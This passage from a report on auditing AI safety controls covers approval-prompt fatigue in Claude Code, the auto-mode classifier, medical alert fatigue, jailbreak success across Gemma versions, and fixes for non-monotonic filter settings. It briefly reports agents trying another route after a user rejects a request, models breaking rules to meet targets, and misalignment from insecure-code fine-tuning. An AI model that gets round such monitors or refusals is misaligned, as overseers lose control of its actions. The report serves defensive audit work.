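The advantage is less clear after accounting for the damage from steering. Strong steering of the clean model and medium steering of the 10% model harmed general language prediction about equally. At those strengths, the 10% model was much less toxic on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on the second dataset (14.3 against 13.3). It also resisted deliberate attacks better under strong steering (38.5% succeeded, against 46%), but with 200 prompts that gap could be due to chance.

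The experiment added toxic text to the clean text, so models trained on more toxic text also trained on more text overall. The extra text could explain some of the improvement, but not the rise in toxicity at the highest shares of toxic text. The experiment also studied offensive language in a small model, so it is not evidence that developers should keep instructions for making weapons in training data.

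Filtering can also help on average but fail on particular questions. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. Reducing insecure code from 90% to 20% of the data lowered the share of misaligned answers from 25.0% to 22.3% under a test prompt that asked for answers in the form of code. Average misalignment never rose as the share of insecure code fell. But when a user offered to grant the model one wish, some mixtures with less insecure code produced more misaligned answers than mixtures with more. The pattern held when the researchers trained six models at each of three key mixtures.

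## How people respond to more warnings and blocks

Many safety controls only warn a person or ask for approval, and the person decides what happens next. If a stricter setting produces so many warnings that people stop reading them, it can lead to more harm than a looser one, even if the control works as designed.

Suppose a coding agent proposes 100 dangerous actions, and a control asks the user to approve or reject every action it flags.

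| | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions flagged | 60 | 90 |
| Share of those flags that the user heeds | 90% | 50% |
| Dangerous actions stopped | 54 | 45 |
| Dangerous actions that go ahead | 46 | 55 |

A test of the control alone would show that it missed 40 dangerous actions at the looser setting and 10 at the stricter one. A test that included the user would show that more dangerous actions go ahead at the stricter setting, 55 compared with 46 at the looser one. The proof for a plain threshold filter doesn't cover this case, because a user can override a flag.

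If a setting flags a share *d* of dangerous actions and people heed a share *h* of those flags, the setting stops a share *d* × *h* of dangerous actions. The stricter setting in the example is safer only if people heed more than 54/90 = 60% of its flags on dangerous actions.

### Why people might heed fewer flags

A stricter setting usually adds more false alarms than useful flags. Suppose 100 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. The looser setting might flag 300 actions, of which 60 (20%) are dangerous, while the stricter one flags 3,000, of which 90 (3%) are. The user then gets ten times as many prompts, nearly all of them false alarms.

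People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, as in the image-labelling experiments described in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026). In those experiments, combining several people's judgments usually reduced the misses but increased them when only 10% of the images were targets. If each person misses a target more than half the time, a majority vote will miss it even more often. An operator therefore can't assume that a second reviewer will solve the problem.

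Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who gets tired. The reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then reliability falls by 2 percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. When the control sent 64% of actions to this reviewer, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent every action, 57% did. The simulation shows that fatigue could cause more dangerous actions to get through when more actions are reviewed, but Turan assumed the rate of decline rather than measuring it in people.

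### Approval prompts in a coding agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user before doing either. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is careless. If 3% of requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of all requests, and so will someone who rejects 3% at random. To tell the two apart, a tester has to know which requests are dangerous.

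In an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one permission prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

If the earlier prompts caused that decline, a stricter setting that moved users from the first situation to the second would have to flag 3.4 times as many dangerous actions to break even. That is impossible if the looser setting already flags more than about 30% of them.

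Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random, so the testers who saw it late may have differed from the others, perhaps by clicking faster. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so a bad command would have harmed them less. And the experiment compared early prompts with late ones rather than a looser setting with a stricter one.

In August 2026, Anthropic replaced most of these prompts with auto mode, which became the default on several of its paid plans. Auto mode allows low-risk actions, such as reading files, and sends riskier ones to a classifier. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might mislead it. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the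 user. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment.

The classifier's two stages are a realistic example of the trade-off. A fast first check leans towards blocking, and a slower second one reviews whatever the first flags.

| | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions flagged, per 10,000 | 850 | 40 |
| Dangerous actions flagged | 93% | 83% |

Suppose a developer sent these flags to a person instead of blocking the actions automatically. The first check alone would be the stricter setting, with about 21 times as many false alarms. It would be safer only if the person's rate of heeding flags on dangerous actions stayed above 89% of its level with both checks. (The detection rates come from only 52 real cases, so this threshold is approximate.)

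Anthropic has a commercial interest in auto mode, but it acknowledges that the classifier, with its 17% miss rate, may do worse than careful manual review. Anthropic's experiment suggests that few people review carefully for long.

### When fewer prompts didn't help

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a result that doesn't fit a simple account of fatigue. 113 people who didn't work in software each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading recent bank transactions, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action. For the second group, a model allowed some actions and asked about the rest. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

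| Who decides | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when the system asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| A model, then the user | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| The user's own rules, then the user | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The group that received the most prompts blocked the largest share of unrequested actions. People who set their own rules chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved most of what the assistant asked to do. Their approval rate was high partly because choosing "never" blocked actions without a prompt. But they still blocked the smallest share of actions of the three groups, even counting those automatic blocks.

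The sessions lasted about 11 minutes, and 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. The three designs also differed in more than the number of prompts, and Yan recruited some of the third group separately, without random assignment. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out fatigue in long sessions, but it shows that cutting the number of prompts isn't enough to improve decisions.

Asking users for confirmation more often can also be useful. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents that asked for confirmation either at several points during a task or only at the end. Tasks took 13.5% less time with the intermediate checks, and 81% of participants preferred them. The study didn't measure safety, but its results suggest that the setting with the fewest prompts may not be the best.

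Evidence from longer periods is harder to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews of AI agents' code, done by 400 people over seven months. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

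Yu and colleagues consider habit the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of the code's quality, and the agents may have improved. The drop in comments is weaker evidence than it seems, because reviewers usually say less about changes they approve.

### Reminders and drug alerts in medicine

Medical researchers have studied this problem for much longer. Electronic health records remind clinicians about recommended care, such as a vaccine that is due, and warn them about dangerous drug combinations. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts received by 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013.

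Clinicians' acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per patient visit (95% confidence interval 18% to 40%). This is a relative change, so a rate of 20% would fall to 14%. The next table applies it to a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders at three per visit, which is close to the typical figures in the study.

| Reminders per visit | Acceptance rate | Reminders accepted per 100 visits |
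|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 41 |
| 2 | 29% | 57 |
| 3 | 20% | 60 |
| 4 | 14% | 56 |
| 5 | 10% | 49 |

If extra reminders cause the decline, the total number that clinicians accept would peak at about three reminders per visit, and a fourth would lower it. But the study compared clinicians with each other and didn't change how many reminders anyone received. Clinicians who get more reminders may differ in other ways, although Ancker and colleagues adjusted for several of these, including how many illnesses the clinicians' patients had.

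Acceptance was also 10% lower for every 5-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no clear difference. Acceptance of new reminders generally did not decline over time, though only six had enough data to check. These results suggest that uninformative reminders are more of a problem than a heavy workload or long exposure.

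Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, so that rate had little room to fall. High override rates are common elsewhere too. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviews 44 studies and estimates that clinicians override 79.8% of drug interaction alerts. Many overrides are justified, for example when the doctor already plans to monitor the patient. Reviewers judged anywhere from 3.2% to over 90% of overrides inappropriate, depending on the study. Only five of the 44 studies measured what happened to patients.

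People respond differently to hard blocks. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that one hospital's system stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions that triggered a mandatory alert, 54.2% of those that triggered a warning and 1.0% of those that triggered a reminder. The three levels covered different kinds of error, which probably explains part of the gap. Even so, an operator who replaces a block with a warning shouldn't assume that the warning protects equally well.

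### What carries over to AI systems

The medical evidence makes it plausible that people will pay less attention to an AI system's warnings as the number of uninformative ones grows. It also shows that an operator can't determine from an override rate how many overrides were mistakes.

The 30% figure doesn't apply to AI agents' permission prompts. A clinician who accepts a reminder usually takes on extra work, so ignoring it is easier. With a permission prompt, approving is easier, because rejecting it interrupts the user's own task. Clinicians are also trained to judge the advice they receive, whereas a user may be unable to tell what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports about AI agents, found uninformative approval prompts in 31 of them. In one, the prompt named a routine-looking setup script but didn't show the code inside it.

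Whether people heed a warning or block matters only where they can override it. A customer can't approve an answer that a shop's chatbot filter has blocked, but she can look for a way around the filter.

### Avoiding the control

The best evidence of avoidance concerns people who switch prompts off. Of the 290 reports in the same study, 80 involved automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. These are reports of problems, so they can't show how common the practice is among all users.

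Anthropic's usage data show that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts altogether. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research on patient monitors, found similar behaviour among hospital staff, who sometimes ignored alarms and in some cases deliberately disabled them.

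If a share *a* of users switch the control off, it stops only (1 − *a*) × *d* × *h* of dangerous actions. Suppose that in the first example users heed 90% of flags at both settings, and 10% of users switch the looser setting off. The looser setting then stops 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 49% of dangerous actions. If more than 40% of users switch the stricter setting off, it stops fewer, even though those who keep it on still heed 90% of flags.

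None of these figures measures how much switching off increases when a control gets stricter. Automatic approval doesn't always mean that people have stopped paying attention. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic found that experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted agents more often.

These studies also don't measure how often people reword a request after a chatbot refuses it, or take it to a tool with fewer safeguards. An operator can look for reworded requests in her logs, but she can't see what customers do on other tools. Her measured harm rate may therefore fall even if the harm has only moved to those tools.

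Agents can get around a refusal too. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, rejected several requests and then watched the agent try another approach. Rejecting a request therefore may not prevent the harm.

### What an audit has to measure

To find these effects, an auditor has to compare at least two settings with people in the system and measure what happens after they decide. She should assign people to settings at random and give them realistic work in sessions as long as those in normal use. She can then plant known dangerous actions at random points, set up so that approving them does no real harm. For each one, she should record the following:

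| Question | What the answer can reveal |
|---|---|
| Was the control still on? | Users switching it off |
| Did it flag the action? | Misses by the control |
| What did the user decide? | Flags that users ignore |
| Did the harmful result happen anyway? | The user or the agent finding another route |

Anyone who switches off the stricter setting should still count in that setting's results. Leaving them out would hide the harm caused by avoidance.

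The auditor should also track how well people respond over time. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found that only one of 22 systematic reviews gave a working definition of alert fatigue. It recommends measuring alert fatigue as a significant, sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. For an AI agent, that means tracking both how many dangerous actions users reject and how many harmless ones they approve, since someone who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

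Such an audit needs about 380 people at each setting, if each person sees one planted action, to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 54% to 45% in the first example. This assumes a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Planting several actions per person reduces that number, but the auditor then has to analyse the results by person, because one inattentive user may approve them all.

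## What to do when a stricter setting proves less safe

When an audit finds more harm at a stricter setting, the operator needs to know the cause before she can choose a repair. Until then, she can run the system at the setting with the lowest measured harm. The table lists the checks in order of effort, starting with the easiest.

| Check | Finding | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Label and direction | The "stricter" setting blocks less | The labels are wrong, and there may be no reversal |
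| Fresh prompts | The rise disappears | The reversal is unconfirmed, so don't repair anything yet |
| Another way of judging | The rise disappears | Fix the judge and score the answers again |
| Groups of prompts | One group accounts for the rise | Give that group its own setting or filter |
| Model versions | Only one version has the rise | Go back to the other version, or repair this one |
| Other safeguards | The rise needs another safeguard to be on | Change how the two are combined |

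If the rise survives the first three checks and the others don't narrow it down, the fault is probably in the control itself.

### Checking that the reversal is real

Labels are an unreliable guide to strictness, since "high" marks the strictest filter at AWS and the loosest active one at Google. To find out which setting is stricter, the tester can send the same few dozen prompts, from mild to severe, to each setting and count the blocks. She doesn't need a judge to count them with Google's API, because it returns an error with the code "safety" when the safety filter blocks a request. She should also confirm that the filter is blocking at all. Azure, for example, has an "annotate only" mode that flags content without blocking it, according to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*.

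The next step is to repeat the comparison on fresh prompts, with a sample size chosen as in the section on auditing. If the auditor is following up the worst of several comparisons, chance probably exaggerated it, so even a real rise will tend to look smaller the second time. The new set should include several wordings of each request, because testing only one understates how much a model's safety varies, according to *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026).

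If the rise persists, the judge may still be causing it, because its error rates can differ between settings. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives an example in which a judge is 3 points worse at recognising good answers from a new system than from the old one, which makes a real improvement of 2 points look like a fall of 0.25 points. Adding more prompts would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

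A second language model is a weak check, because it may make the same mistake. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) found that an opening apology, which had misled WildGuard, also made nine of 11 language-model judges favour an otherwise identical answer. When the judges compared answers from two different models, the apology shifted win rates by up to 15 points. Panels of judges were more robust but not immune. Rewriting the judge's instructions may not help much either. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) found that judges seldom changed their verdicts when given a new definition of safety that conflicted with their existing one.

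The auditor needs blinded human checks at each setting. In *Single Canonical Prompts*, a judge from another vendor rescored 250 responses, and a person who couldn't see the first judge's labels checked 185. Agreement with the person on unsafe answers was κ = 0.86.

Raw agreement can be misleading because a judge that labels nearly everything safe will have high agreement across versions of the same content, whether or not it can detect harm. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, one judge gave the same safety verdict on translated versions of regulated advice 98.7% of the time, but its chance-corrected agreement was only 0.09.

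### Finding where the rise comes from

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) is an example of such a diagnosis. It compares four generations of Google's open Gemma models instead of settings, but the checks are the same. Mitra used an automated search for jailbreaks and found that attack success rose from 19.0% for Gemma 2 to 33.7% for Gemma 3, then fell to 12.3% for Gemma 4.

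Two of the seven categories of harm account for the rise. Attack success rose from 47% to 83% for cybercrime and from 17% to 80% for misinformation, while the changes in the other five roughly cancelled out. A developer who saw only the overall figure might have retrained the model on every category.

Mitra's own checks weakened some of his earlier claims. He had counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack, which gave Gemma 3 an attack success rate of 69%. Counting only harmful answers halved that rate but left Gemma 3 the least safe and Gemma 4 the safest. A larger judge model confirmed 34 of the 46 harmful labels it reviewed. He also withdrew his claims of statistical significance because he had run the search only three times per model. With so few runs, there is a 10% chance that every run of one model will score worse than every run of another, even if the two are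 equally safe.

An auditor who looks at many groups of prompts will usually find one where harm rose under the stricter setting by chance, so she should test new prompts from that group. If harm rises again, she can keep that group at the looser setting and use the stricter one for everything else.

The evaluator also runs both settings on the previous model to check for a version effect. She then runs both with a second safeguard on and off to check for an interaction. If the stricter setting increases harm only when the second safeguard is on, the two safeguards are interfering with each other.

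Such interference can depend on details that are hard to predict. In *Defenses at Odds*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained six small models with one defence and then another, in 144 ordered combinations covering safety, privacy and fairness. In 57 of them, the later defence reduced its own target risk but weakened the earlier protection. On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, training the model to forget private data raised attack success from 46.7% to 51.0% after one kind of safety training, but lowered it from 29.5% to 25.9% after another. Meng and colleagues trained each combination only once, so the 57 cases don't show how common such conflicts are. Still, a different order or pairing may be worth trying before giving up on either defence.

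### Removing, limiting, reordering or merging settings

Suppose a filter has four settings, each with its own classifier. An auditor runs all four on the same 1,000 draft answers, and the harm rates from loosest to strictest are 12%, 7%, 9% and 4%. Moving from setting 2 to setting 3 stops 15 harmful answers but lets through 35 that setting 2 had stopped. If the two settings were equally safe, a result this lopsided against setting 3 would occur about 0.3% of the time, so the reversal is probably real.

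The simplest repair is to remove setting 3, which leaves rates of 12%, 7% and 4%. Removing it takes no extra computation, and if setting 3 also refuses more harmless requests than setting 2, nobody has a reason to use it. The operator does have to move anyone using setting 3 to another setting.

Limiting the range works best when harm falls up to some point and then rises, as it did with steering strength in *COSMIC*. In the example here, limiting the range would let the operator keep settings 1 and 2 but remove setting 4, the safest.

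Reordering the settings by measured harm keeps every option and gives harm rates of 12%, 9%, 7% and 4%. But the new order will always fit the data used to choose it, so it needs a test on fresh prompts. It may also be wrong for another language or kind of harm.

Merging uses isotonic regression, which replaces the 7% and 9% with their average, giving estimates of 12%, 8%, 8% and 4%. (If setting 2 had been tested on twice as many prompts, its rate would count double and the average would be 7.7%.) Merging makes sense when the audit data show no clear difference between two settings, because 8% is then a reasonable estimate for both. In this example the difference is probably real, and users of setting 3 would still get a harm rate of about 9% from a setting labeled 8%. The operator would do better to run setting 2 at both positions, for rates of 12%, 7%, 7% and 4%.

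### Making blocking cumulative

With cumulative blocking, each setting blocks everything it blocked before, plus everything any looser setting blocks. Setting 3 now runs classifiers 1, 2 and 3. If classifier 1 stops nothing harmful that the others miss, setting 3 lets through 55 harmful answers, because classifier 2 stops 35 of the 90 that get past classifier 3. If 30 of the 40 that get past classifier 4 also get past the other three, setting 4 lets through 30.

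| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Setting 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate, original | 12% | 7% | 9% | 4% |
| Harm rate, cumulative | 12% | 7% | 5.5% | 3% |
| False refusals, original | 1% | 3% | 6% | 10% |
| False refusals, cumulative | 1% | 3.5% | 8% | 14% |

The cumulative harm rate cannot exceed the lowest original rate at that setting or any looser one. How far below that rate it falls depends on whether the classifiers miss different things. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that people who stack safeguards usually assume, without measuring, that the safeguards miss different things. An operator can measure how much the misses overlap by running every classifier on the same stored answers.

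False refusals rise because a harmless answer now has to pass every classifier. At setting 4 they could be anywhere from 10%, if the classifiers make the same mistakes, to 20%, if they all make different ones. The strictest setting also needs up to four classifier runs per answer instead of one. Running them in parallel limits the delay, and running them in sequence saves computation whenever an early one blocks. (A plain threshold filter with a single score already blocks cumulatively, at no extra cost.)

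Cumulative blocking is monotonic case by case for the same reason as a plain threshold filter. Setting *k* releases a draft only if classifiers 1 to *k* all allow it. Setting *k* + 1 adds one more condition, so it can't release anything that setting *k* blocks.

The proof requires every classifier to check the draft that the customer will receive. Suppose 20% of the drafts for one question are harmful. Classifier 1 stops 90% of the harmful drafts, classifier 2 stops 50%, and neither stops any harmless ones.

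| Design | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| Setting 1 | 0.20 × 0.10 = 2% |
| Setting 2, both classifiers check one draft | At most 2% |
| Setting 2, each classifier checks a new draft and the system releases the last one | 0.82 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 8.2% |

In the last row, classifier 1 passes 82% of drafts, but its approval gives no information about the draft that reaches the customer. An operator whose settings are safety prompts could easily build this setup by accident, because each prompt produces its own text. Checking all four prompts would also take up to four full generations. She could instead generate one draft and use the stricter settings only to decide whether to release it.

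Even with a single draft per request, the model can write a different draft each time it gets the same question, and the stricter setting may happen to get the harmful one. The expected harm is still no higher at the stricter setting, but a guarantee for each pair of runs requires both to use the same random draws, so that the model repeats the same draft. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) describes how to make different models sample from one source of randomness, which cut the samples needed for some comparisons by up to 75%. But shared randomness doesn't make the text identical when the prompts differ. Storing the draft and running every classifier on it is simpler.

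After any repair, the operator should rerun the audit and include harms that the repair didn't target. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (2025) examines how a defence against one risk can change a model's exposure to others.

### Why the result expires

Software engineers rerun old tests after every change, a practice called regression testing. Language model developers need to do this too, because a new version can be less safe than the old one. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested old and new versions from nine model families on the same 40 scenarios, in which an agent could break rules to meet a performance target. The share of misaligned runs fell in five families and rose in four. Two of the increases were too large to attribute to chance, from 40.0% to 62.8% for Grok and from 6.3% to 21.2% for GPT.

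These results cover only one configuration per version, so they don't show how often an update changes the order of a control's settings. But the two settings in the invented example differ by only 2 points, and an update that moves harm rates by 15 or 20 points could easily affect one setting more than the other.

An average can also improve while individual answers get worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports that no signal reliably predicts negative flips, cases that were right under the old version and wrong under the new one. A tester therefore has to rerun the prompts, including every kind in use. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), attack success against newer GPT models rose by 18% on prompts with images but fell by 4% on text alone, so a text-only retest would have shown an improvement.

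Guardrails can also react to changes around the prompt. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested five guardrails and found that adding one harmless, irrelevant document to the context could change their verdicts. If a shop starts attaching product manuals to each question, its filter receives different inputs even if customers ask the same things as before.

The judge needs retesting for the same reason. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge whether documents answer a search query. With one judging prompt, Llama 3.1 misjudged 6.7% of the cases that Llama 3 had judged correctly.

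| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| New model version, fine-tuning or merging | All settings, on the old prompts and some fresh ones |
| Filter added, removed or updated | The direction of the setting, then all settings with the new filter in place |
| New language, images, tools or attached documents | All settings, on a sample of the new kind of prompt |
| New judge or judging prompt | Stored answers from the last audit, scored by both judges, with human checks |
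| No known change | A small fixed set of prompts every month |

The first row follows *ReCatcher* (2025), which tests code-writing models separately after fine-tuning, merging and new releases. Operators should test every version they deploy. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), three model families showed a gap between how often generated code worked and how often it was secure. The gap was smaller in the newest version than in the first, but it had widened in between.

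The monthly check is meant to catch unannounced changes. In *Content Filter Severity Downgrade* (2026), an Azure customer reported that a filter had stopped blocking certain questions, although they hadn't changed the filter's configuration. The examples were harmless requests for news, and Microsoft's reply didn't confirm any change to the filter, so this may have been an improvement or a misunderstanding. A dated monthly record would have helped settle which it was.

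A fixed set of test questions can miss changes in what customers ask, so the operator should also sample live traffic at random. Schultzberg makes a similar point about companies that release changes based on offline tests. Once they stop measuring real outcomes, they can't tell when the tests stop predicting them. For a safety control, the operator can generate answers to the sampled questions at a neighbouring setting and have them judged without sending them to customers.

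### What an audit report must state

General guidance on reporting already exists, including ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) asks evaluators to use the same scoring and graders across versions and to check automated scores against human judgments, but it leaves refusal testing out of scope. A report on monotonicity needs some further details. It should state:

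- the decision that the audit informs, and which result would lead to which action, as *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends
- the settings, their order, and how the auditor confirmed the direction
- the model version, system prompt, temperature, other active safeguards and test dates
- where the prompts came from, how many there were, and which languages and kinds of request they covered
- the harm measure, including how it treats refusals and whether the rate covers all cases or only answered ones
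- the judge's version and instructions, with its error rates at each setting according to human checks
- whether the claim is case by case, average, by group or under attack
- for each pair of settings, how many prompts became harmful and how many became harmless, with confidence intervals
- the tolerance margin, what the auditor fixed in advance, and every comparison she made
- any repair, and the results of the retest
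- the changes that would make the result out of date
- who paid for the audit, and the auditor's ties to the vendor.

Some details, such as working jailbreaks, are dangerous to publish. ISED also advises keeping part of the test set private, because developers may train later models on published prompts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, recommends giving the omitted details to an independent third party and printing that party's statement in the report.
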